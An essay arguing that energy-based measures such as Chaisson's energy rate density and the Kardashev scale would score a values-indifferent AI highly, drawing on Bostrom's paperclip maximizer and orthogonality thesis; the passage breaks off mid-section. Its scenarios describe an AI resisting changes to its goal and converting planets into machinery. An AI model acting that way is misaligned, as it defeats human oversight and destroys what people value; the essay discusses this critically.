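# Would Energy and Complexity Measures Count an AI Indifferent to Our Values as Cosmic Progress?

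## What is being measured, and what is a values-indifferent AI?

Several scientists and writers have tried to put very different things, from galaxies to cities, on a single numerical scale. Some of these scales measure energy. The Kardashev scale, for instance, ranks civilizations by the total power they command. Others measure complexity, which is roughly how many different parts a thing has and how intricately they connect. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) combines the two by proposing energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second per gram of its mass, as a measure of complexity for stars, animals and societies.

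Chaisson's scale puts stars low, plants and animals higher, and human societies higher still, which fits a common feeling about where the interesting things in the universe are. But it also puts some machines above people. His figures, in ergs per second per gram, are about 2 for the Sun, nearly a million for a thinking human brain and some 30 million for a modern jet aircraft. The jet's rank bothers hardly anyone, because people built it and fly in it. But an artificial intelligence that gave no weight to human interests might run far more energy through its hardware than any human society does, and build things more intricate than any city. If people rank above stars because their number is higher, the same reasoning seems to rank that machine above people. Anyone who treats a rise on the scale as progress has to accept this result or explain where the reasoning fails.

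### Free energy, entropy and dissipative systems

The energy that matters in these accounts is free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do work. When a lump of coal burns, no energy disappears, but once the heat has spread through the room, nobody can run an engine on it. Lineweaver and Egan (2008), in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics*, give free energy as F = U − TS, where F is the free energy, U the total internal energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. They compare U to money in the bank and TS to the fee for taking it out. If total energy and temperature are fixed, free energy falls as entropy rises. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, a system loses 300 joules of free energy for every joule per kelvin of entropy it gains.

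Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's overall state. *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) uses the example of a bouncing ball. Each bounce turns some of the ball's motion into heat, a faint jostling of the molecules in the ball and the floor. The molecules can share that energy in vastly more ways than the ball could carry it by moving as a whole, so the ball comes to rest. A resting ball never jumps back up, because that would require an enormous number of molecules to push the same way at once.

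A dissipative system is a structure that persists only while energy flows through it. The currents in a pan of heated water are an example. Under gentle heat, the water stays still and warmth spreads slowly upward. If the heat is strong enough, rolling currents form and carry the warmth to the surface faster, then vanish when the heat is turned off. Lineweaver and Egan class galaxies, stars, black holes, hurricanes and living things as dissipative systems. In their account, such structures appear wherever a difference in temperature, density, pressure or chemistry is steep enough, and they reduce that difference more quickly.

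Living bodies do the same with food, and so, in a way, does the whole planet. The Earth returns as much energy to space as it receives, but it emits about twenty lower-energy photons for each photon of sunlight it absorbs. The outgoing radiation therefore carries more entropy than the sunlight, and nearly everything alive on Earth depends on that difference. The second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls, allows order to build up in one place as long as more disorder goes out into the surroundings.

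Nothing complex arises or lasts without free energy, but having more free energy does not make a system more complex. Lineweaver (2013), in *A simple treatment of complexity*, cites the physicist Charles Bennett's example of a vat of nitroglycerine, which has more free energy than a human body but is much simpler. Lineweaver also reckons that the universe's store of free energy was greatest early on, because matter had not yet collapsed into clumps, yet at that time there were no stars, planets or anything else that any current definition would count as complex. This objection does not apply to Chaisson's number, which counts the energy passing through a system rather than the stock inside it.

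### Three separate claims

People who speak of cosmic progress often claim together that complexity has risen over cosmic time, that a given number measures complexity, and that a higher number is better. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Lineweaver points out that the question of whether complexity is rising is ambiguous. It could refer to the average complexity of the universe or to that of its most complex object, and to a passing trend or a lasting one. The most complex object may keep getting more complex for a long time, but he argues that the average must eventually fall unless physicists find an endless supply of new sources of free energy. Otherwise, the universe is heading for heat death, a permanent equilibrium with no structure left. *Entropy and Frenesy* (2026) dates this idea to Lord Kelvin in 1851. Anyone who bases a belief in cosmic progress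 only on rising complexity is therefore relying on a trend that will probably reverse.

The claim that energy rate density measures complexity needs its own evidence, because Chaisson defines complexity in words, as intricacy, variety and involvement among a system's connected parts, while energy rate density is power divided by mass. Many other measures of complexity have been proposed. Lineweaver reports a survey by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who sorted them by whether they measure how hard a thing is to describe (in bits), how hard it is to create (in time, energy or price) or how organized it is, for which Lineweaver cannot name a unit. Lineweaver declines to combine them, and compares doing so to squeezing human intelligence into one dimension.

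Only the claim that a higher number is better concerns value. Students of evolution have had the same problem with the word "progress". *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory* (De Cesare, 2026) defines progress as change towards the better, which has a descriptive part (something changed in a certain direction) and a normative part (the change was an improvement). *Human Evolution and Progress*, an abstract from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, divides the idea in the same way. It gives the example of bacteria, which can make all their own components, while human beings depend on other organisms. Judged by self-sufficiency, the change from bacteria to humans is a decline. The facts about the change are the same under any standard and do not determine which one to use.

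Talk of progress can still be meaningful. The paper *Evolutionary Progress* argues that careful definitions of "direction" and "improvement" settle much of the disagreement among biologists, and that a moderate form of progress is still defensible. But the step from direction to improvement needs its own justification, and it is easy to take without noticing. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement founded in 2022, treats growth in captured free energy as progress. Its *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* moves from a supposed thermodynamic tendency to the aim of following the "will of the universe".

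In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against inferring rising value from rising complexity. He accepts calling the long trend towards complexity, knowledge and consciousness "progress", but doubts that the record so far tells us much about the future. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, before any observers evolved there. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success. His other objection matters more here. Even if complexity reliably keeps rising, everything people value could disappear along the way. Bostrom does not predict this outcome, but his argument needs only the possibility. If complexity can keep growing while everything of value disappears, then complexity alone cannot explain why some complex things are good.

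### The paperclip maximizer and the orthogonality thesis

The best-known example of such a loss comes from Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which imagines a superintelligence whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. In the scenario, a well-meaning team makes a bad mistake in designing the machine's goal. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change that goal.

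Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on which final goals it can have, so a very clever system could have a goal that seems stupid to us. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which a system can have whatever its ends are. He allows some minor exceptions. A very simple mind might not be able to hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

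Critics reply that a mind superior to ours in virtually every domain would also be superior in ethics, and would work out that some things are not worth doing. Bostrom answers that such a mind might grasp the moral truth and still act on a standing desire strong enough to override it, or might plan superbly but lack some further faculty needed to understand moral facts. These answers show that the critics have not ruled out the paperclip maximizer, but not how likely anyone is to build one. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, which is that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and that this is true of machines the laws of physics allow as well as of theoretical models. That possibility is enough here, because a claim that more energy or more complexity is always better has to hold in every possible case, however unlikely.

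A values-indifferent AI is a capable AI that, unlike a star, has goals of its own, but it gives no weight to what humans or other sentient beings care about. It need not be hostile, and it could understand human values very well but use that understanding only to predict what humans will do. The danger comes from its pursuit of resources. Bostrom argues that matter and free energy help with almost any project, so agents with very different final goals would have similar reasons to gather as much of both as they could, and human bodies and cities are made of usable matter.

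The definition leaves open whether the AI is conscious. Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions an artificial intellect's inner conscious life but adds "if it has one". The proviso matters because a conscious AI could be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, and a galaxy of contented paperclip makers would not obviously be worthless. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. The complaint against the indifferent AI cannot simply be that it is a machine, and any example used to test a measure has to state whether anyone in it is conscious.

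### Four test cases

In the finished stockpile case, an AI has turned all available matter into identical inert objects and stopped. Nothing is still running, including the AI's own hardware, and no conscious beings remain. This departs from Bostrom's original story, which is full of working factories. It may also be an unlikely ending, since Bostrom notes that even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources indefinitely, if it lost nothing by doing so, to repeatedly check that it had made 32. The case is still useful because it separates the product from the activity of producing it.

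In the expanding machine economy, an AI keeps building and computing and never stops of its own accord, and nothing in it is conscious. Physically, it would look like the future Bostrom describes for a superintelligence without rivals, in which a sphere of infrastructure spreads from its home planet at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter out of reach. Morally, it resembles what he had earlier called an "uninhabited society". That earlier scenario does not require a single rogue AI. Uploaded human minds compete with one another and hand over more and more of their mental work to standardized modules, until the economy consists of highly capable components and no people. In a later version of the passage, he calls the result "a Disneyland with no children". Raemon (2022), in *Takeoff & Takeover*, places that version at the start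 of a collection of essays.

Natural dissipative systems, such as stars, hurricanes, and black holes with their surrounding discs of gas, are another case. They process energy, some of them on a scale no civilization has approached, but they have no goals and, as far as anyone has reason to think, no experience. Someone who counts a machine's energy flow as an achievement must either count a storm's too or explain why not.

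The low-energy civilization is a flourishing conscious society that uses little power. Bostrom's nearest equivalent is what he calls eudaemonic agents, who keep their consciousness and their taste for humour, love, games and music while more efficient competitors grow up around them. He observes that they might lose the competition only in a mild sense, in that their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing but their numbers do not fall. A scale that tracked their share of the total would show them in steep decline, even though their lives could be as good as ever.

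To pass, a measure has to rank these four in an order that someone could defend on reflection. This follows Bostrom, who asks whether we would "upon reflection" favour a world in which alien complexes had replaced human-type ones. The standard is lenient and does not presuppose one theory of value. A person who thinks that only conscious experience matters will put the low-energy civilization first and rank the other three equally. A person who values intricate structure for its own sake could place the machine economy well above the stockpile, and could perhaps see some value in a star. Either order is acceptable if its defender still holds it after considering what each case contains, and can give a reason for it beyond the size of the number.

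## How is energy rate density calculated, and what does it rank highest?

Chaisson writes energy rate density as Φₘ and calculates it like this:

Φₘ = energy passing through the system per second ÷ mass of the system

Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, uses the Sun as an example. The Sun emits 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 ergs per second per gram (erg/s/g), or 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A person who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day uses energy at a rate of about 130 watts. Dividing by a body mass of 70 kilograms gives nearly 2 watts per kilogram, or about 20,000 erg/s/g. Per gram, people use energy about ten thousand times as fast as the Sun emits it, although the Sun's much greater mass gives it a far larger total output.

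Chaisson's sequel, *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric* (2011), extends the calculation to brains and machines. The table gives the best-known values from the two papers, except for the last row, which comes from Chaisson's 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*, as the physician Solis (2023) reports in *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*.

| System | Energy in the calculation | Mass in the calculation | erg/s/g |
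|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | starlight and other radiation | visible matter | 0.5 |
| Sun | sunlight | the whole star | 2 |
| Plants | sunlight stored by photosynthesis | living plants | 900 |
| Animals | resting metabolism | the body | 40,000 |
| Human brain | the brain's metabolism | the brain | 150,000 |
| Human society | all the energy people use | people's bodies | 500,000 |
| Boeing 747 | engine power | the aircraft | 27,000,000 |
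| Pentium II chip | electric power | the chip | 100,000,000,000 |

Some of these figures are rough. Chaisson says a 747 has a mass of 180 tons and engines that produce up to 110 megawatts, which works out to about 6 million erg/s/g, not 27 million. Chaisson's 2014 figure for a thinking brain, nearly a million, is several times the value in the table and would put the brain above human society. The Milky Way's value drops to 0.1 or less if its mass includes dark matter, but neither that nor the lower figure for the 747 changes the order of the table.

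The figure for society depends on a more important choice, which is what mass to count. Chaisson takes the 18 trillion watts that humanity uses, about 2,600 watts for each of seven billion people, and divides by the mass of their bodies alone. He leaves out buildings, roads and machines because, he says, what matters is the energy flowing through the human aggregate. But most of that energy flows through engines and furnaces. The historian Spier (2011) points out in *Complexity in Big History* that if it flowed through human bodies, humanity would cease to exist at once. Adding just 1.25 tonnes of possessions per person, less than the weight of Chaisson's average car, would lower society's energy rate density to that of a single human body.

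It is also unclear which energy to include. Spier reports a calculation by the Dutch scientist Lucas Reijnders, who included the energy that Aboriginal Australians released by burning large tracts of land. By that calculation, their society had an energy rate density ten to a hundred times that of the average American in 1997. Spier finds it unsatisfactory to conclude that Aboriginal society was far more complex than an industrial society.

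These choices decide whether society outranks its members at all. If a system consists of parts with masses m₁, m₂ and so on, and nobody counts the same energy twice, then

Φ(whole) = (m₁Φ₁ + m₂Φ₂ + …) ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + …)

The energy rate density of a whole is the average of its parts' densities, weighted by mass, so it can never exceed that of the highest-scoring part. Two Suns score the same as one. An average therefore cannot show that a whole is greater than the sum of its parts, though Chaisson presents society's high score as an example of this. Society outranks the individual because the calculation includes the energy that machines use but omits their mass. Complexity, as Chaisson defines it in words, lies largely in the connections among parts. Energy rate density can reflect those connections only indirectly, if well-connected things also happen to use more power per gram.

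### A scale fitted to a ranking

Chaisson arrived at the formula by looking for a quantity that scientists could define and measure, not by deriving it from a theory of complexity. Energy was the obvious candidate, but far more energy flows through stars and galaxies than through anything alive, and he thought life on Earth "likely more complex than any star or galaxy". So he divided by mass. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), he repeats the argument with a star and an amoeba, adding that "any biological system is surely more complicated than any inanimate entity". In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (2015), he uses a star and a flower.

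Chaisson chose the formula so that stars would score low, so their low score is no evidence that energy rate density measures complexity. Any evidence has to come from cases he didn't use to choose the formula. Spier, who is sympathetic, says the rest of the table correlates clearly with "intuitively defined levels of complexity". This is modest support, since the same intuitions suggested the formula.

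Fitting a scale to a prior ranking can be legitimate. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt warm and cold. They later trusted thermometers over their own skin because different instruments agreed with one another and temperature helped to predict other things, such as when water boils and how much a gas expands. Energy rate density would need comparable success before people should trust it over their own judgement about what is complex.

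Solis argues that energy rate density has not been independently tested as a measure of complexity. He compares Chaisson to a medical researcher who claims that a new test detects every heart attack, but who used only that test to diagnose them. A proper trial would compare the results with electrocardiograms and established blood tests. Solis concedes that complexity has no agreed standard of this kind. But no single test can identify lupus, an autoimmune disease, either, so doctors diagnose it from a combination of signs. He thinks researchers should likewise check a new measure of complexity against several existing ones.

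Dividing power by volume would also pass the original test, ranking people and plants above today's Sun, because the Sun's density is not far from that of living tissue. But the two formulas give opposite results for the Sun's future. On Chaisson's figures, when the Sun becomes a red giant, it will be about 50 times as bright as now and 100 times as wide. Its power per gram will have risen about sixtyfold, while its power per unit of volume will have fallen by a factor of about 20,000. The intuition that life is more complex than a star gives no reason to prefer either formula.

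Chaisson has also abandoned an intuition because of the formula. He once wrote that the Milky Way was as complex as the life in a tide pool or a tropical forest, but after calculating its low energy rate density, he withdrew the comparison as a "subjective impression". He may well have been right to do so, since galaxies are mostly loose collections of stars. But he had rejected total energy as a measure because of another impression, that an amoeba is more complex than a star. Without a rule for deciding which impressions to trust over the formula, a surprising score for a new kind of system could be a discovery about the system or a fault in the formula. There is little reason to trust the scale in such cases until some independent evidence can tell the two apart.

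### Bacteria, tomato plants and dying stars

Solis lists several surprising energy rate densities from *Cosmic Evolution*. Azotobacter, a common soil bacterium, can reach 10 million erg/s/g, 20 times the figure for human society. The gut bacterium E. coli reaches a million. Paramecia, which are also single-celled but have a more elaborate internal structure, reach only about 10,000. Bacteria in very poor surroundings may run at about 1, half the Sun's value. That last figure contradicts Chaisson's later statement that living systems outrank normal stars and galaxies "without exception".

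Chaisson's more detailed tables also conflict with his ranking of animals above plants in complexity. They list 22,500 for maize and sugarcane, 13,500 for wheat and tomatoes, and 7,200 for oaks and beeches, but only about 4,000 for fish and 3,000 for lizards and snakes. By these numbers, a tomato plant is more than four times as complex as a lizard, and maize is slightly more complex than the human body.

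Old stars also rank high. Chaisson expects the Sun to reach 120 as a red giant and about 2,000 shortly before its fuel runs out, more than twice the average for plants. A star ten times as massive as the Sun starts at about 600 and reaches 4,000, the same level as a goldfish, when it fuses oxygen.

One of Chaisson's replies is that his values are averages, and that a fair comparison must use the same kind of rate for each system. A horse, in his example, uses about 8,000 erg/s/g at rest and 500,000 at maximum exertion. Animals should be compared at their resting rates, so the higher figure doesn't make a galloping horse as complex as human society. This reply works well for racehorses, birds in flight and galaxies that flare up for a few tens of millions of years.

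Averaging over the Sun's whole life would keep its energy rate density in single figures, because the final phase lasts under ten million years out of some twelve billion. But Chaisson treats the late rise as a real increase in complexity rather than a temporary burst. He says layers of different elements form around the ageing Sun's core, and he cites the rising number as a success for the measure. If the rise from 2 to 120 is evidence that the number tracks a star's structure, the further rise to 2,000 has to count as well, and the star then outranks the average plant.

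Solis reports two explanations from *Cosmic Evolution* for the bacteria's high scores. The first is that Azotobacter can survive hard times in a dormant state that uses very little energy, so its long-term average may be much lower than its peak. The second is that small organisms have a large surface area for their volume, and a single cell has to carry out all of life's functions alone. Solis replies to the first that E. coli and paramecia do not form spores, and that plants can lie dormant for long periods as seeds. The second may well be correct, but it does not help the measure, because it means that a high score can be a sign of small size.

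Chaisson's more general reply is that exceptions are inevitable and that the overall trend matters more than any single value. Chaisson says physicists look for broad patterns, while biologists notice the abnormal cases. A few outliers would barely weaken a broad correlation, but the problem within biology is not limited to a few outliers. Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020), in *Life's Energy and Information*, re-analysed Chaisson's biological estimates and found no support for the claim that more advanced forms of life use more energy per unit of mass. They argue that most forms of life stay within universal limits, at around 1 watt per kilogram, or 10,000 erg/s/g.

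Chaisson reports that the great majority of animals fall between 3,000 and 100,000 erg/s/g, although the largest weigh about a hundred billion times as much as the smallest. He names body mass as the biggest cause of variation among mammals, and says that climate, diet and habitat also matter. He limits his claim to broad categories, such as mammals compared with reptiles, and does not apply it to individual lineages. That limit is reasonable, but it means that a single organism's score is weak evidence of its complexity, and the same would be true of a single machine.

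### Jet engines and vacuum cleaners

In a comment at the end of Chaisson's 2012 chapter, Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, calls energy rate density the best attempt to quantify complexity that he has seen, but says no one will accept that a jet engine is 1,000 times more complex than a mammal. He also objects that it makes cycling ten times more complex than playing the violin. Chaisson's figures, 200,000 erg/s/g for cycling and 50,000 for the violin, differ by only a factor of four, but the objection works just as well with that factor. Chaisson attributes cycling's high score partly to the difficulty of balancing, whereas Solis points out that nearly all the effort goes into moving the rider's weight with large leg muscles.

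Chaisson accepts that aircraft are among the most complex things known, rather than treating the jets as outliers. He suggests that anything able to operate in three dimensions, whether an insect, a bird or a plane, needs extra complexity to do so. His only qualification is that the machines are not more sentient than people. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means trusting the measure over a strong contrary judgement, and the measure has not been shown to deserve that trust. Flying also takes a great deal of power, however complex the flyer is.

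Chaisson has given up the highest score in the table, the Pentium II's. He now thinks it "probably futile" to calculate values for single computer chips, because a chip does nothing by itself and the measure suits whole systems better than their parts. But a brain does nothing by itself either, so applying the rule evenly would also remove the human brain. People would then appear in the table only as bodies, at 20,000, which is half the average for mammals and less than a quarter of the value for jays and parrots.

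Even if chips are excluded, other machines still rank above the human brain. Chaisson gives a MacBook laptop 280,000 erg/s/g, nearly twice the brain's value. Spier and his son calculated that their vacuum cleaner used about 180 watts per kilogram, or 1.8 million erg/s/g, more than ten times the brain's value. Spier says that people design such machines to spend energy on outside tasks, such as cleaning a room, and that the machines do not use it to become more complex themselves. He therefore declines to use energy rate density to measure complexity, and treats it only as an indication of the energy that complex things need.

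Chaisson rejects as teleological the idea that powered devices have a fundamentally different kind of complexity because they serve the people who built them. Solis would exclude cars, aircraft and chips because, although they have many interacting parts, they do not organize themselves, adapt or behave in unexpected ways, so they are not complex systems by the usual criteria. Excluding devices for either reason would take the jets out of the ranking. Both reasons rely on a standard other than energy, and neither would clearly apply to a machine that repaired and redesigned itself.

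The comparison between machines and animals is also uneven. Chaisson warns against comparing one creature's resting rate with another's active rate, but a machine has no resting metabolism and uses no energy when switched off. His value for the average car, about a million erg/s/g, assumes six hours of driving a day and counts only those hours. If it were averaged over the full day, like his figure for the human body, it would be about a quarter as large and fall below the value for human society.

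Chaisson describes his measure as a flow of free energy, but according to Solis, he acknowledges in *Cosmic Evolution* that the values he gives there are for total energy, including energy lost as useless heat. An efficient system therefore scores lower than a wasteful one of the same mass that does the same job. Solis thinks this is especially unfair to the brain, which does far more than a chip on much less energy. Correcting the figures would be hard because someone would have to decide how much of the energy a city uses, for instance, does useful work.

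Chaisson calculates an energy rate density of 64,000 erg/s/g for ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, and 95,000 for its successor, UNIVAC. The Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s reaches 320,000, a desktop computer of 1990 has 200,000, and the MacBook has 280,000. The figure thus rose fivefold from ENIAC to the Cray-1 and has since fallen slightly. Since roughly the time of the Cray-1, by his account, the number of transistors on a leading chip has grown from 6,000 to several hundred million. If complexity means having many different parts with intricate connections, computers became far more complex while their energy rate density hardly changed. Chaisson says that the growth of energy rate density parallels Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but his figures do not support this after the 1970s. Engineers kept finding ways to do more with each watt,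 and energy rate density does not capture that improvement.

### Too little and too much

Chaisson argues that each kind of system has an optimum range of energy flow, not that more energy always brings more complexity. A plant dies if it gets too little light or water, or too much heat. A massive star builds up ordered layers as its energy flow rises, until the flow exceeds what the star can withstand and it explodes as a supernova. About a century ago Alfred Lotka, a pioneer of mathematical biology, proposed that evolution tends to maximize the total flow of energy through living systems. Chaisson says he finds no such law of maximum power in his data, and no law of minimum power either.

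This range answers the objection that an explosion must be the most complex thing of all. It doesn't explain the ranking of jets, since an airliner in normal flight is well within its range and still scores more than 50 times as high as human society. It also makes the measure harder to interpret, because a rising value within one kind of system can mean either that structure is growing or that the system is about to fall apart. A botanist can find a plant's limits by experimenting on other plants, but the upper limit for a civilization or a new kind of machine might become known only when it broke down.

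## What would the energy measures say about an AI that converts planets?

AI hardware already scores higher than the average human society on Chaisson's scale. Nvidia's current GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet of 72 AI chips. HPE, which sells a version of it, lists it at about 1,500 kilograms with a rated power of 132 kilowatts, roughly what a thousand human bodies use. That is 88 watts per kilogram, or 880,000 erg/s/g, compared with Chaisson's 500,000 for society and 150,000 for the human brain. At the cabinet's peak draw of about 155 kilowatts, the figure exceeds a million.

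Nvidia's newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, uses more power. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240 kilowatts per rack, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling equipment sized for 227 kilowatts. If the new rack weighs about as much as the old one, its energy rate density is about 1.6 million.

These scores are less impressive than they look, since Spier's vacuum cleaner scores 1.8 million. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson 2014) gives about 2 million for people in developed countries, who use 12.5 kilowatts each, so a rich society still outranks both racks. But the comparison favors society, because the rack's weight includes its steel frame while society's score leaves out everything people own. If 1.25 tonnes of possessions per person were included, the average society would score less than one-fortieth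 as much as the GB300 rack.

The rack's score depends on which parts are counted. In the version that Lenovo sells, the computing happens in 18 trays that weigh 29 kilograms each. A tray holds four AI chips rated at 1,400 watts each and two ordinary processors rated at 300 watts each, so it scores about 2.1 million. That is more than twice the score of the whole rack, because the trays use most of the rack's power but make up only about a third of its weight. Including the pumps, the building and the power station would lower the score further.

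### Machines built from Mercury

In the expanding machine economy, suppose that an AI takes the planet Mercury apart and turns it into a swarm of solar collectors and computers that surrounds the Sun and uses all its light. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the calculation is:

3.8 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 3.3 × 10²³ kg ≈ 1,150 W/kg ≈ 11.5 million erg/s/g

That is 23 times the score of human society, although nobody in the machine economy is conscious. It is less than half of Chaisson's 27 million for a Boeing 747, but nearly twice the corrected figure of 6 million. Chaisson puts the physical limit for any solar device at about 70% efficiency, so if only the energy that the collectors convert counts, the machines would score at most 8 million, still 16 times society's score.

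An AI that converted more planets would score lower. The machines around Mercury's orbit already use all the sunlight, so extra matter adds mass without adding power. Converting Venus would lower the score to about 730,000. Converting the Earth, which would be the largest loss to anyone living there, would lower it to about 340,000, and the score would drop below that of today's human society partway through. Adding Jupiter would bring it down to 2,000, about twice the average for plants. The AI could raise its score again by throwing most of this matter away. None of these changes has much to do with whether the AI's expansion is good.

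Drawing the boundary around the Sun as well as the machines has an even larger effect. The Sun is about six million times as massive as Mercury, so the combined system scores about 2, the same as the Sun did before the AI arrived. Chaisson would probably leave the Sun out, as he does for plants, which also live on sunlight. But for human society, he counts the mass of living bodies and leaves out machines. Under that rule, an economy made up only of machines has no mass to divide by and therefore no score. Counting the machines' mass would give it a score, but that score would not be comparable with the 500,000 for society.

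### When the work stops

The system might score millions on the last day of production, but the finished stockpile scores zero once it has cooled, because no usable energy flows through it.

A defender of the measure could welcome the score of zero for a heap of cold paperclips, which does seem worthless. But if a higher score is progress, the AI was making progress as long as its factories ran, and lost all of it when they finished. The factories existed only to make paperclips, and nobody was better off while they were running.

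Adding up the energy a system uses over its whole history would remove the sudden reversal, because the stockpile's past energy use would still count. But the total wouldn't depend on what the energy was used for, so an AI that burned its fuel in an open fire would score as high as one that used the same amount to build something.

The stockpile could also be arranged so that it does not score zero. Suppose the AI leaves the Sun burning and builds a shell of paperclips around it. The paperclips absorb all the sunlight, warm up, and give the energy off again as heat. As much energy passes through them as passed through the machines, so with the same mass they would score the same 11.5 million. Chaisson has a way to avoid this, since for plants he counts only the sunlight that photosynthesis stores and ignores the rest, which merely warms the leaves. The same rule would give the paperclips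 zero, but anyone applying it has to judge which energy does something worth counting, and cannot do that from the number alone.

### The Kardashev scale

The Kardashev scale avoids the question of what mass to count, because it uses only power. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964, with three types of civilization that command power on the scale of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later made it continuous with this formula, in which P is power in watts:

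K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

Every tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to K. Chaisson's estimate that humanity uses 19 trillion watts gives a K of 0.73. The machines around the Sun use 20 trillion times as much power, which gives a K of 2.06. That value stays the same however many planets the AI adds to the machines.

The table compares the other cases with a hypothetical low-energy civilization of a billion people who use 600 watts each. That is Chaisson's figure for early farming societies, but people with efficient lamps, motors and medical equipment could do much more with it than early farmers did.

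| System | Power (watts) | Mass counted | erg/s/g | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human society today | 1.9 × 10¹³ | people's bodies | 500,000 | 0.73 |
| Low-energy civilization | 6 × 10¹¹ | people's bodies | 100,000 | 0.58 |
| Machine economy | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Mercury | 11,500,000 | 2.06 |
| Machine economy | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Mercury, Venus and Earth | 340,000 | 2.06 |
| Machine economy | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Mercury and the Sun | 2 | 2.06 |
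| Finished stockpile, cold | 0 | any | 0 | none |

The stockpile has no K because it uses no power, and zero has no logarithm. K is zero at a million watts and falls without limit as power approaches zero.

Kardashev meant to rank civilizations, so a star's energy counts on his scale only once someone harnesses it. This excludes natural objects but not an AI indifferent to our values, which controls its power as fully as any government or species could. Someone might reasonably refuse to call the AI a civilization because nobody in it is conscious, but that objection relies on consciousness, which has no term in the formula.

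K can also rise while a planet becomes unfit for the people on it. Nearly all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat, and Chaisson estimates that another 4,800 trillion watts released at the Earth's surface would warm it by about 3°C, even without any greenhouse gases. A civilization that drew this much from nuclear fuel would have a K of 0.97. Humans would have a strong reason to stop well before that point or move their industry into space. An AI that needed neither crops nor a mild climate could carry on, and its K would keep rising.

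### The same power for different lives

These results all occur because energy rate density depends only on power and mass, and K depends only on power. Two systems with the same power and mass therefore get the same scores, however much they differ in other ways.

Bostrom thinks a computer could run a conscious mind. If so, and if each mind needed 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, the machines around the Sun could support about 2 × 10²⁵ minds. In one future, the machines run that many happy lives. In another, they use the same power to calculate digits of pi, and nobody is conscious. In a third, they run just as many lives of constant misery. All three futures score 11.5 million erg/s/g and have a K of 2.06. Almost everyone would think the first is far better than the third, and if they are right, neither number measures how good a future is. Squaring the power, dividing it by volume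 or putting it on a logarithmic scale would not help, because the inputs are the same in all three futures.

Suppose two human societies have the same population and each uses 2,600 watts per person, but people in one are free and healthy while most people in the other are slaves who tend the same engines for a few owners. These societies would also have identical energy scores, so the argument does not depend on conscious computers.

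The three futures may not tie exactly, because different programs draw slightly different amounts of power even on the same hardware. But the differences depend on how hard a program works the chips. Engineers write stress tests that push a processor to its maximum power while computing nothing anyone wants, and a machine economy that ran only stress tests would outscore one that ran happy lives but worked its chips less hard.

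A more serious reply is that an imperfect measure can still be useful. Doctors find thermometers helpful even though two patients with the same temperature may have very different illnesses. Energy use might likewise be a rough sign of how well things are going, even if it is not what makes them go well. The same-power argument does not rule this out, but it does mean that the sign is only as good as the link between energy and what people care about. All our experience of that link comes from a world in which living beings built the machines and used what they produced. The machine economy removes those beings, so the fact that the link held in human history gives little reason to trust the measure there.

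### Efficiency lowers the score

Solis's complaint that energy rate density penalizes efficient systems also applies to the Kardashev scale. If a society did everything it does now with half the energy, most people would consider that an improvement, yet its K would fall by 0.03.

NVIDIA says that a Vera Rubin rack can produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its earlier GB200 rack. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. An operator that needed no more tokens than before could run its new machines more slowly, which would lower their energy rate density, or run fewer of them at full speed, which would leave energy rate density unchanged and lower total power. Neither choice would raise a score, even though customers would lose nothing and the operator would spend less on electricity.

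People usually use the savings from efficiency to do more. Chaisson warns that efficiency gains may backfire in this way, and gives the example of drivers who buy cars that need less fuel and then drive further. AI hardware fits the pattern, since the Vera Rubin rack draws far more power than the GB300 despite getting more out of each watt. But efficiency and energy use rise together only as long as someone wants more output, so a supporter of the energy measures can't count on this pattern to keep the scores from misleading people for long. If a society was content with what it had, its score would fall with every improvement in efficiency. The measures would favour an AI with an unlimited appetite for paperclips, because it would always want more output and so its score would not fall.

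Physics does set a minimum energy for some kinds of computing, but the minimum is not fixed. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

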